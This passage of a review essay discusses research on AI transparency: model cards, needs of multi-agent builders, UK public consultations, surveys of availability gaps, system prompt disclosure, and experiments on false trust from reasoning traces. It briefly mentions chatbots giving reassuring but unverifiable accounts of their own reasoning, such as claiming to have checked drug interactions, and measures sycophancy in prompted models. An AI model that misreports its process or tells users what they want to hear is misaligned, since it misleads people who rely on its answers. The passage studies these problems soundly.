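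The analysts had more basic trouble, and almost half could not correctly explain what the model did. Four took it for a general text classifier, and one thought the training dataset was the model. Three who answered correctly weren't sure of their answer. Readers struggled partly because they had to combine two cards, one for the original model and one for the version adapted to sentiment analysis. The experts had predicted that non-specialists would struggle, but the extent still surprised the researchers. One analyst said they would lose patience after 30 or 40 seconds.

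Crisan and colleagues also built an interactive card. It began with a short summary in plainer language and hid technical details until the reader opened them. Readers could enter their own sentences, disagree with the model's label and compare results for different groups. The card showed a warning when a group was very small. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found this card easier to read and understand.

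The setup of that comparison favoured the new card. The analysts saw it after they had puzzled over the standard one, and its designers ran the study. The new card added interaction but also changed the wording and layout, and the researchers point out that a developer could add its summaries, warnings and visual cues to an ordinary card. Some analysts wished the new card had kept the standard card's link to the model's code and files.

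Neither card helped the analysts much in judging risks. The interactive one offered test sentences about sensitive subjects, but only four analysts thought such features could stimulate discussion. Another analyst agreed that unintended uses mattered but asked how they were supposed to know what was unintended. A specific entry, such as the FLUX.1 card's warning against using the model for fact-checking, helps more with that question than a general statement about ethics.

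### Debugging, clear limits and the "catch-22"

Builders have more to inspect in newer systems. In a multi-agent system, several programs based on language models divide up a task and pass work to one another. In a medicines app, for example, one agent might look up the drugs, a second might check for interactions and a third might write the reply. If the reply is wrong, any of the three agents could have introduced the error.

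Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built such systems and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer, and five had non-technical ones, such as product manager or designer. Only one question was directly about transparency, but the interviewees kept returning to it.

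Some interviewees wanted to see the system's inner workings so that they could debug it. One wanted to know what information an agent had each time it made a decision. Another wanted a log showing what each agent had looked up, which tool it had chosen and why. A third thought it was too early to offer this kind of transparency to ordinary users. Others were more concerned that people didn't know what the tools could not do. One complained that "the user doesn't know the limitations, the dos and the don'ts". Another observed that companies list what a product can do but very rarely what it can't.

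Naik and colleagues sort these needs by audience.

| Audience | What the interviewees thought it needed |
|---|---|
| Developers | Detailed logs, a view of what each agent knows, and open code that lets others repeat a result |
| Users | Clear limits, a short account of the system's purpose, evidence that it works, and a readable picture of how the agents cooperate |
| Governance: auditors, regulators and the organisation itself | Records of how the system used data, plus information on training data, known biases, licences and effects on people |

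The first two rows mostly concern behaviour, and the third mostly concerns procedure. Serving all three audiences with one document would be difficult, because a full log would overwhelm most users and a short summary would omit what an auditor has to check.

The "catch-22" in the title comes from one interviewee's account of how organisations adopt these systems. An organisation needs transparency before it can trust a system with important work, but it shows little interest in transparency until it relies on the system. At first, potential customers mainly want to know whether the system works. Builders therefore have little reason to invest in transparency early, even though a log is useful only if it already exists when something goes wrong.

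The problem may be less circular than the name suggests. The same interviewee expected people's first demand to be "prove it", and proof that a system works is a kind of behavioural transparency. The customers in this account want information about performance first, and ask only later for the logs and documentation that would help them find out why the system failed.

All 13 interviewees were builders at the same company, so the table's second row mostly shows what builders believe users need. Builders do not always agree with official guidance on those needs. The engineering standard IEEE 7001 sets out six levels of transparency for users, from almost none to a continuous explanation that adapts to the person. In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) surveyed and interviewed designers, who considered transparency important and wanted help with it, but many found the standard's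 recommendations not particularly appropriate.

### What members of the public asked for

In 2021 the UK government was preparing a standard for what public bodies should publish about their algorithms. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, commissioned the research firm BritainThinks to ask the public for its views. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) reports that the firm recruited 36 people, 32 of whom completed the study. Few had thought about the subject before. CDEI's *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2021) gives this as the reason for holding more than five hours of discussions and exercises instead of a quick poll.

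Participants considered three uses of algorithms: a car park camera that reads number plates, police software that predicts where officers will be needed, and a program that scores job applicants' video interviews. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average trust was 7.5 for parking, 4.7 for policing and 3.9 for recruitment.

At the start of the study the participants had little interest, but once they had seen the examples they wanted to know almost everything. When they saw mock-ups of the information, some admitted they would read very little of it, though most still wanted all of it to be available somewhere. In the final phase they designed a two-tier format with the researchers. The first tier would give people a few facts before or when they encountered the algorithm, and the second would hold the full information for anyone who looked for it.

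| Information | Score in an earlier ranking, out of 9 | In the first tier? |
|---|---|---|
| How the algorithm works | 7.21 | Yes |
| Why the organisation uses it | 7.18 | Yes |
| Its risks | 5.82 | No |
| Whom it affects | 5.70 | No |
| What data it uses | 5.12 | No |
| How to ask questions or raise concerns | 4.42 | Yes |
| Who is responsible for it | 3.88 | No |
| Technical details | 3.52 | No |
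| Which companies are involved | 2.15 | No |

Contact details came only sixth in the ranking but moved into the first tier during the group discussions. One participant called them "the main one", explaining that they would need to know whom to contact if something went wrong. Risks moved down during the discussions. Some participants worried that reading about risks would make anxious people more anxious, and one preferred not to know about risks they could do nothing to avoid.

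Participants wanted more information when the stakes were higher. For the car park, they thought a sign at the entrance and a website were enough. They thought job applicants should learn about the algorithm, including its criteria for picking candidates, before applying. For policing, some wanted to keep the data itself secret in case criminals exploited it.

The UK participants were thinking about decisions that public bodies might make about them. In *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users about tools that people choose for themselves. They left security and privacy out of the recruitment material to avoid prompting participants. Published information on these subjects rarely influenced which tool people chose, and they often found it incomplete or hard to believe.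 Popularity was the main factor for 14 of them, and ten of those took it as a sign that a tool was secure. Popularity is weak evidence of security, since most of the other users have probably not checked either. Participants wanted independent evaluations and information they could call up when they needed it.

Personal stakes may also explain why some people want to see more of a system's workings. In *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a study of chatbots for mental health, young people valued being able to trace how the chatbot reached a conclusion so they could judge its accuracy themselves. The prevailing view was that withholding information, whether good or bad, was disempowering and unethical.

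### Disclosure in layers

The UK participants' two tiers are a form of the layered disclosure that the ICO recommends for explaining decisions. Crisan and colleagues' interactive card also has two levels. The short version can omit information as long as the long version includes it.

The hardest decision is what to put first. The UK participants put a description of the algorithm, its purpose and a contact in the first tier, and its risks in the second. This makes sense for someone whose job application a program will score, because they need to know that the program exists and where to complain. The person asking a chatbot about ibuprofen would get more from a warning that the chatbot can miss dangerous drug combinations, so a format that suits public services may not suit a chatbot.

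The UK participants expected journalists, researchers and charities to examine the second layer for them. When BritainThinks asked earlier in the study which kind of access mattered most, only 9% chose detailed information for these experts, while 38% chose simple information for citizens about decisions that affected them directly. Some later gave more weight to experts' access after realising how little they would read themselves.

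The government combined this work with advice from specialists. *What is our new algorithmic transparency standard* (2021), by the government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), describes workshops in which officials and outside experts discussed what public bodies should publish and in what format.

### What a small sample can establish

Interviews are good at uncovering reasons. One insurer's account is enough to show that an explanation method can fail because it keeps selecting unusual customers, but not how many insurers have had the same problem. Cao and colleagues found that 14 of 21 users went mainly by popularity. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 45% and 83%, and this sample was not random, because they recruited volunteers through an online research platform. They caution that their findings may not reflect users'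 needs at scale, and BritainThinks also warns against generalising from its percentages.

The choices researchers offer can also shape the answers. Open Government Partnership's *Strengthening Algorithmic Transparency in the United Kingdom* explains that, before consulting the public, officials had drawn up a shortlist of information they could make available. The ranking of nine categories therefore cannot reveal demand for anything officials had left out. The evidence of demand for contact details is stronger because participants brought them up before the researchers presented them as a category. Cao and colleagues suspect that asking people to sketch screens steered them towards solutions that fit on a screen.

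Learning about a subject can change what people ask for, as it did in the UK study. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) sets out a way to measure this for medical systems. In one workshop, participants rate the minimum transparency they would accept in each of five scenarios. In the next, they hear a 20-minute briefing on explainability and its limits, then rate the same scenarios again. Comparing the two sets of ratings would help distinguish settled preferences from first reactions.

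Interviews can also show that people use the same word for different things. Some UK participants took the category "data" to mean their own personal details rather than the data the algorithm used, and they gave it a higher priority when they did. BritainThinks added data privacy as a separate category. One of Crisan and colleagues' analysts read "bias" in the model card as a technical fault in fitting a model to its data, not as discrimination. A larger sample would not correct such misunderstandings, which is one reason to talk to people before writing a questionnaire. Smith and colleagues ran a focus group alongside their 2026 survey, but many surveys give respondents only a short label such as "training data", so researchers can't tell how respondents understood it.

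## Surveys of what users, builders and policymakers want

From October 2025 to April 2026, Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 end-users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers (including people who advise on AI policy). The respondents lived in 27 countries, but about two-thirds were in the United States or South Africa. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents were under 35, and most used generative AI, such as chatbots, every day.

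The researchers then held a two-hour focus group with 20 end-users, picked at random from those who had volunteered for further sessions. These volunteers probably care more about transparency than most users do.

### Agreement on aims

End-users, builders and policymakers wanted much the same things. When respondents chose the two aspects of AI tools that mattered most to them, accuracy and privacy were the most common choices in every group. End-users were more likely than the other groups to choose accuracy, and builders were more likely than end-users to choose understanding how the tool works. Respondents also chose up to two goals for transparency. The top two were privacy and safety and reliability for end-users and policymakers, and privacy and fairness for builders.

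People who agree that a system should be accurate may still disagree about what that means. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. But some people meant that the system should cite sources, some that it should give expert opinion, and some that it should be willing to state unpopular views. A link to a medicine's official leaflet would satisfy the first group but might irritate the third. The 49% is approximate because two people who independently classified a sample of the answers agreed only moderately.

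Smith and colleagues asked about 13 specific kinds of information, which they divided into two sets:

- **User-facing:** labels saying that something is AI, plain-language explanations, confidence indicators, limits on what the system should be used for, sources, and system prompts
- **Governance:** training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, comparisons with other systems, privacy information, and ways to report or contest an error

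The sets roughly match behavioural and procedural transparency, except that system prompts are procedural and comparisons of accuracy are largely behavioural.

Respondents rated all 13 items as important. The group averages ran from 3.97 to 4.75 on a five-point scale, so the ratings do little to separate what people need from what they would merely like. Respondents could rate every item highly because they didn't have to choose between them.

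How important people consider AI labels depends heavily on how the question is asked. End-users rated the labels' importance at 4.33 out of 5 on average. But when respondents had to pick the two aspects that mattered most, only 13% to 15% of end-users and builders picked knowing that something is AI-generated, compared with a third of policymakers. Other surveys seem to find much stronger demand. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that Americans feel strongly about being able to tell whether people or AI made a picture, video or text. According to Futurism, 76% called this extremely or very important.

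These results are compatible. Pew asked about material whose origin may be unclear, while Smith and colleagues asked about using AI tools. A label is more useful to someone who comes across a photograph on social media than to someone who has opened a chatbot and already knows it is AI. Smith and colleagues object to calling laws that mainly require such labels "transparency" laws, since the name suggests that legislators have dealt with the other parts of transparency too.

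### Calculating the availability gap

To find out where people lack information they value, Smith and colleagues calculated an availability gap for each of the 13 kinds of information by subtracting its availability from its importance. Importance is the average rating, converted from a scale of 1 to 5 to a scale of 0 to 100, so that a 3 becomes 50. To measure availability, they asked whether the AI tool each person had used most recently, or used regularly, provided the information. Availability is the percentage of "yes" answers among all "yes" and "no" answers.

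For end-users, importance averaged 81.9 and availability 46.9, a gap of 35 points. The paper's text and the caption to its main chart give slightly different average gaps, and subtracting the averages produces a third set.

| Group | Importance | Availability | Importance minus availability | Gap in the text | Gap in the caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-users | 81.9 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 35 | 35.6 |
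| Policymakers | 83.2 | 60.2 | 23.0 | 22 | 23.0 |
| Builders | 83.7 | 65.1 | 18.6 | 17 | 19.4 |

The paper does not explain the differences. They could arise if the researchers averaged each person's answers first in one calculation and each item's answers first in another. The groups rank in the same order every time, and the end-users' gap is always close to twice the builders'.

The size of a gap is harder to interpret, because an importance score of 82 does not mean that 82% of people want the information. If everybody rated an item 3 and half of them could get it, the gap would be zero, although half would still go without. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a yes-or-no measure from a rating makes the result uncertain. Comparisons between groups are safer, because all three rated importance almost equally. The difference between the gaps for end-users and builders therefore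 comes almost entirely from availability, which differs by 18 points.

In response to a separate question, only 28% of end-users said current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. People with larger gaps also tended to think current practices served them less well.

Confidence indicators had a gap of 55 points for end-users, 30 for policymakers and 29 for builders. If end-users valued these indicators about as much as the average item, the gap implies that only about 27% said they could get them. Training data and system prompts also had some of the largest gaps in every group. Similarly, companies scored lowest on training data properties in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The smallest gap in the survey was 4 points, for policymakers' access to sources.

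### What a "no" or a "don't know" means

The survey measured whether people thought information was available, and they could be wrong. For example, a ChatGPT or Claude user who says that it has no public documentation is mistaken, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish long system cards. Only 29% of end-users knew of system cards, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. The figures for model cards were 32%, 76% and 70%. End-users who knew of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, while builders rated it at 80.

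Of the 400 respondents, 121 did not know whether independent audits were available, and 112 did not know whether information about training data was available. For user-facing information, the number was between 10 and 35. Smith and colleagues left these answers out because a person might not have looked for the information, remembered it or understood the question.

Leaving out people who answered "don't know" is reasonable, but it affects the results. Suppose 28 people out of 100 say audits are available, 42 say they are not and 30 don't know. Availability is then 28 out of 70, or 40%. Counting everyone would lower it to 28% and widen the gap by 12 points. The gaps for governance information therefore describe only people who felt able to answer, and they probably understate how many people lack the information in practice.

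### Is the gap a sign of power?

Smith and colleagues call the availability gap "a power signal". They argue that builders have more influence than end-users over which kinds of transparency companies develop, so the results suit people with technical knowledge. Their main example is model cards. The interviews with model-card readers support the claim about technical knowledge, since even analysts who used such models at work struggled to understand a model card.

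However, the survey recorded opinions over a single period. It provides no evidence about who influenced a company's decision to publish something, or whether a different group would have chosen differently. Smith and colleagues list simpler reasons for a gap: groups may have different levels of access, some people may not be able to find information that exists, and two people may see the same information and disagree about whether it is enough.

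Their results on privacy fit the simpler reasons well. Among builders, 80% said privacy information was available, compared with only 66% of end-users, though both groups get it mainly from the privacy policies and settings of the tools they use. The researchers suggest that builders know where to look and how to interpret what they find. Builders may also use different products, or paid versions with more settings, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in access.

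Recruitment could have widened the gap too, because a builder who knows someone who studies AI transparency is more likely than most to have heard of a model card. Smith and colleagues write in the main text that they recruited builders mainly through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for payment, but in an appendix they write that they did so mainly through their own professional networks. The totals are more consistent with the appendix. The researchers found 110 respondents through their networks, and there were only 56 policymakers, so if all the end-users came from Prolific, at least 54 of the 94 builders must have come through the networks.

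Power and knowledge can both be part of the explanation. A company that writes 200 pages for specialists has decided whom to serve, and builders who can read those pages benefit. The two call for different remedies. If end-users cannot find information that exists, a link and a short summary might be enough. If companies never collect what end-users need, end-users or someone acting for them would have to influence the design, which is why Smith and colleagues recommend designing new forms of transparency with them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask people from each group to look for the same 13 items in the same product and record what they find.

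Because all three groups had large gaps for confidence indicators, training data and system prompts, Smith and colleagues treat these as unmet needs and do not apply the power argument to them.

### How priorities change with the task

Each respondent also considered two scenarios and picked the three additions to an answer that they would find most useful. In the first scenario, which was the same for everyone, a chatbot answers a question about the location of the magnetic north pole. The second depended on the group. End-users asked about the causes of a headache that had lasted four hours, policymakers asked about current standards for AI transparency, and builders had to choose a model for a new chatbot. The table gives the percentage who put each item in their top three.

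| Information | North pole (everyone) | Headache (end-users) | Standards (policymakers) | Choosing a model (builders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 74 | 66 | 54 | 55 |
| Sources | 64 | 74 | 73 | 43 |
| Confidence | 48 | 39 | 45 | 48 |
| Usage limits | 14 | 44 | 18 | 38 |
| Training data | 20 | 22 | 20 | 31 |
| Comparisons with other systems | 10 | 9 | 5 | 19 |
| System prompt | 17 | 9 | 18 | Not offered |
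| AI label | 14 | 7 | 18 | Not offered |

Explanations, sources and confidence stayed among the top choices throughout. Usage limits changed the most, chosen by 12% of end-users for the question about the pole and 44% for the one about the headache. The same people answered both questions, so a difference between groups cannot explain the rise. The rise supports the argument by Suresh and colleagues that people's needs depend on what they are trying to do, not only on their job.

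The wording of the options explains some of the rise. In the north pole scenario, the stated limit was that the system was for "educational study support" and not for final academic claims, which is of little use to someone who wants to know where the pole is. In the headache scenario, the statement that the system was not for diagnosis or treatment came with advice to consult a medical professional. End-users may have chosen it because that advice told them what to do next. The result is better evidence that users want specific, relevant warnings than that they want statements of limits in general.

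The focus group also thought limits were important when the stakes were high. In one of its scenarios, a chatbot suggests stress or indigestion to a woman with chest pain, who turns out to be having a heart attack. That scenario made the need for a warning hard for participants to ignore.

The most popular addition in the north pole scenario was the explanation, which 74% of respondents put in their top three. In it, the chatbot said that it had reviewed several sources and selected the one with the strongest scientific consensus, and that its data might be out of date. Respondents had no way to check whether it had done so. In the dangerous reply about ibuprofen, the chatbot similarly said it had checked the interactions. People may have wanted a true account of how the chatbot reached its answer, but a reassuring sentence is much easier for a developer to supply.

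Builders gave governance information higher priority when they had to choose a model. The share who put at least one governance item in their top three rose from 56% to 77%, and the average number of such items rose from 0.85 to 1.19. This makes sense, because a team will use the model it chooses for months and needs to know more than whether one answer is right.

However, the scenario encouraged this change. Smith and colleagues told builders that some of the models offered more transparency about how they were built and governed. They also cut the user-facing options from six to four by removing the AI label and the system prompt. In the first scenario, respondents overall had used an average of about 0.3 of their three choices on those two options. If builders had done the same, and then redistributed those choices in proportion to their others, governance items would have gained about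 0.1. The actual increase was 0.34, so removing the options probably explains only part of it.

Policymakers' choices changed less. Smith and colleagues point out that in the scenario they were still judging a chatbot's answer, as an end-user would, rather than making a regulatory decision. Their choices therefore reveal little about what they would need to regulate a company.

### Whether people want to see system prompts

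System prompts were rarely among the top three choices in these scenarios, but most people say they want to see them when asked directly. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 users of conversational AI in 19 countries, more than half of them in the United Kingdom or the United States. Of all respondents, 67.9% wanted some form of transparency about system prompts, 21.1% said it depended on the situation and 11% did not want it. Only 12% had been completely unaware that system prompts existed.

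Those who said it depended often mentioned sensitive tasks, such as legal, medical or financial questions. Others became curious when a chatbot refused a harmless request, because they suspected a hidden instruction was responsible. The most common reason for wanting to see the instructions, which 74.3% of participants chose, was to feel confident that the system was open about how it worked. Many also wanted to learn what the system could and could not do.

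Over half of respondents saw no personal reason not to see the prompts, though some worried about getting too much information. When the researchers listed general arguments against publishing the prompts, 73% accepted that attackers could exploit the wording and 57% that people could misuse the system.

The participants who wanted transparency at least sometimes then chose when they would like to see the prompt. About 60% chose their first use of the system, 55% chose the settings menu, and 55% chose system updates. On average, they picked more than three moments. For each moment, they also chose a form, such as the full text, a summary or an explanation.

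| Moment | People who chose it | Wanted the full text | Wanted a summary of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 58 | 27.6% | 32.8% |
| In the settings | 53 | 47.2% | 15.1% |
| System update | 53 | 17.0% | 15.1% |
| Switching models | 48 | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Start of a session | 43 | 20.9% | 25.6% |
| After an unwanted answer | 32 | 28.1% | 9.4% |
| Start of a new chat | 28 | 17.9% | 39.3% |
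| During a chat | 18 | 38.9% | 22.2% |

Across all the moments, the full text made up 27.0% of choices and a summary 22.8%. Neumann and colleagues' overview presents these as shares of participants, but they are shares of 333 choices, so someone who picked four moments counts four times. The results for each moment are more informative than the totals. People favoured a summary when they were about to start something and the full text in the settings, where they would go to look for it. This split resembles the two tiers that members of the UK public designed for government algorithms. For an update, the most popular form was a notice of what had changed.

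A summary at the start is also more practical, because few people would read a full system prompt before asking about a headache. Neumann and colleagues collected nine system prompts that Anthropic had published, and these averaged about 11,700 characters, or roughly 2,000 words.

About 79% of participants also wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it without restriction. The most popular option, chosen by 20%, was to set preferences and let the system adjust the prompt. Some participants feared that their own changes would make the answers worse.

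The order of the survey may have increased demand for transparency. Before the questions about transparency, participants had read examples of real prompts, allocated points to risks such as bias, and rated values such as privacy and accountability. This made their answers better informed than answers to a quick poll, but it also reminded them of reasons to be suspicious. Participants also did not have to give anything up for transparency. In Smith and colleagues' headache scenario, where choosing the system prompt meant giving up something else, 9% of end-users put the prompt in their top three.

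### Reading a prompt and predicting behaviour

Even people who read the full prompt might not learn how the chatbot will behave. Neumann and colleagues warn that language models do not reliably follow their instructions, especially in long conversations. Users may also misjudge the effect of instructions that the model does follow.

For *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support, and to predict how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers compared these predictions with scores calculated from the model's internal activity as it processed each prompt. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed, expecting more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated.

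The scores are an imperfect standard, since they come from one small model and predict its behaviour instead of measuring it in conversation. The researchers also had to convert the participants' ratings to a different scale, which they admit may have exaggerated the errors. Still, if people misjudge prompts they wrote themselves, they will probably misjudge a company's prompt too.

To help participants, Karny and colleagues also showed about half of them a colourful chart of the predicted traits before they talked to their chatbot. On seven-point scales, these participants rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But they revised their prompts about as often as the participants without the chart, ended up with similar chatbots and felt no more able to predict unintended behaviour.

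They did report more trust in the chatbot at the end (5.60 compared with 5.13), but this is weak evidence of an effect, because the change in trust during the study did not differ significantly between the groups. If the chart raised trust, it did so without any measured improvement in the chatbots. The task was fairly easy and lasted only ten minutes, so the chart might be more useful to someone trying to fix a chatbot that had gone wrong. If the study had surveyed only satisfaction, the chart would have looked like a clear success.

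### Why liking something does not show that it helps

People often have to guess what a feature would be like to use. In *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 74 people compared two versions of a program that estimated how positive or negative their writing was. One version gave only an overall rating, and the other also coloured each word to show how it affected the rating. Before trying them, participants expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate, though both used the same model. After trying both, they were evenly split on which they preferred.

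Some found the colours distracting, and others lost confidence when they saw the program misjudge a word. About a quarter of those who preferred the simpler version wrongly believed that it considered the context of their writing. Hiding the details had made the program seem more capable than it was. A preference can therefore rest on a misunderstanding that more transparency would have corrected.

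Even after using different kinds of explanation, people do not always prefer the one that helps them most. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from photographs whether a plate of food contained more than a certain share of fat. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. The advice came with either a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised or photographs of four plates it had classed as similar. Participants trusted and preferred the lists, but they were better at spotting the AI's mistakes with the photographs.

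Participants' preferences also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own, and these participants preferred the photographs. A researcher who asked about preferences in only one of these experiments could have recommended the wrong design for the other task.

Such results arise partly because people like explanations that agree with them. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants judged an explanation in about a fifth of their written comments by whether it mentioned factors they already thought important or irrelevant to the decision. Someone who believes that age should not affect a loan may dislike an explanation that mentions age, even if the model did use it. But this is the explanation they most need, because it gives them a reason to object.

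People sometimes prefer the explanations that help them make better decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, with advice from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who also saw explanations written by a language model gave them the best ratings for clarity, understanding and trust. They got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the model's answer. The researchers could distinguish this case from the plates of food only by scoring participants' decisions, because both cases had a favourite explanation.

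## Experiments with explanations and reasoning traces

Researchers can test whether an explanation improves decisions by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording how they use it. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Early experiments used small statistical models, and recent ones use the reasoning traces of language models.

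### A visible model and its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression, the same type of model as the hospital's bleeding program. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and number of bathrooms, and then the model's prediction. Some participants also saw the model's weights, including $350,000 for each bathroom. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and the two versions were almost equally accurate.

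In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so it was simulatable in Lipton's sense. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions followed those. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because on ordinary apartments it was more accurate than the participants' adjusted estimates.

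In an experiment on predicting apartment prices, the last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers invented it to make the model fail, since the model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this prediction less than those who could not, even though the weight that caused the error was on their screens. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made the most accurate estimates, and people who saw the weights made the least accurate ones.

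A second experiment with prices closer to the US average gave much the same results. In the third, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those with visible weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of visible weights almost disappeared. Both results fit the researchers' explanation that the weights had distracted participants from the apartment itself.

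If that explanation is right, a warning about the case can help more than a description of the model. A doctor using the hospital's program would learn more from the warning "date of birth missing" than from the formula. However, participants in the first two experiments received a flat payment, so they had no financial reason to study the weights carefully, whereas a doctor has more at stake but also less time.

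### The same robots, two audiences

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied members of the public. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 undergraduates on an AI course with 83 people of similar age and education who had no knowledge of programming or AI.

Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots took identical actions but described them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one announced each action ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. The numbers were the robot's learned estimates of how good each possible action was, but they were unlabeled, and participants did not know what they were. Each person then ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in each robot, and their willingness to give it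 a second chance.

The robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall. The students preferred it to the one that announced its actions on all five measures, while the other group clearly preferred it only for friendliness. The groups differed most over the numerical robot. The students ranked it as more intelligent than the announcing one, but the other group saw no clear difference in intelligence among the three. Overall, the odds of a higher ranking for the numerical robot were about twice as high among the students.

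The students had recently taken exams on reinforcement learning, the method that had produced the numbers. This knowledge may have helped them guess what kind of numbers these were, but they could not have worked out from it which number belonged to which action or why the robot chose one action over another. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, the students more so. Kaur and colleagues had found a similar problem among working data scientists, who were confident about charts they had misread.

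This study is the closest thing to a direct test of how specialists and ordinary users read the same explanation, but its specialists were third-year undergraduates, not researchers. A researcher could ask for the labels or examine the robot's program. The study also measured only opinions. Finding out whether the students' training helped or harmed their judgement would have required asking both groups to predict when a robot would fail.

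### False trust in a chatbot's answers

Language models can justify any answer in fluent prose, including a wrong one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, examined how this affects people who cannot check the answer themselves. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Such participants know enough to follow an explanation but can seldom solve the problem.

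Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. A different model wrote the explanations and arguments afterwards, so they could not be a record of how R1 reached the answer.

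Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Someone who accepts five answers, two of them wrong, has a false trust of 40%. Someone who accepts all eight has a false trust of 50%, because half the answers in the experiment were wrong.

| What participants saw | Answers accepted | False trust |
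|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| Explanation in favour | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% |

People who saw only the answer did little better than they would have by accepting every answer. The next table separates the right answers from the wrong ones. The share of wrong answers caught is 100% minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

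| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 45.8% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 56.2% |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 53.1% | 60.4% |

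Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures for acceptance of right answers, 60.9% with the answer alone and 76.0% with the trace. Since half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers caught should equal twice the overall accuracy minus the share of right answers accepted. With these figures, that is about 47% with the answer alone, 45% with the trace and 53% with arguments on both sides. By either calculation, the trace made almost no difference to how many wrong answers people caught.

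### Whether the traces only persuaded

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". They also write that only the arguments for and against reduced false trust compared with the answer alone. Their table contradicts this, because false trust was lower in all four other conditions than with the answer alone.

With the trace, acceptance of right answers rose by almost 15 percentage points, while acceptance of wrong ones stayed at 54%. If the trace had only persuaded people, both would have risen by similar amounts. Instead, people with the trace were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they judged as many answers correctly as people with arguments on both sides. The explanation in favour fits the researchers' description better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, although it raised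 acceptance of right ones by nearly 14. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations did increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

This may be because a reader with school mathematics can follow a sound derivation and gain justified confidence in it, but cannot find the faulty step in an unsound one. The trace would then help only when the answer is right. The person asking about ibuprofen most needs help when the answer is wrong, because accepting a wrong answer is much worse than doubting a right one. For that person, the arguments for and against look like the better choice.

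The experiment is too small to settle the matter. In the second table, the percentages for right answers and for wrong answers each come from about 100 judgements, so chance could produce a difference of 13 or 14 points between two groups. People accepted more right answers when they saw the trace, but the increase is only just larger than that. The improvement in catching wrong answers when people saw arguments on both sides is seven points, well within the range chance could produce. The uncertainty is greater still because each person made eight judgements, which were probably related. The paper's main results include no significance tests.

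False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. If participants behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, false trust would be about 9% with the answer alone and 7% with either the trace or the two-sided arguments. The differences would look small, but people would still accept about half of the wrong answers.

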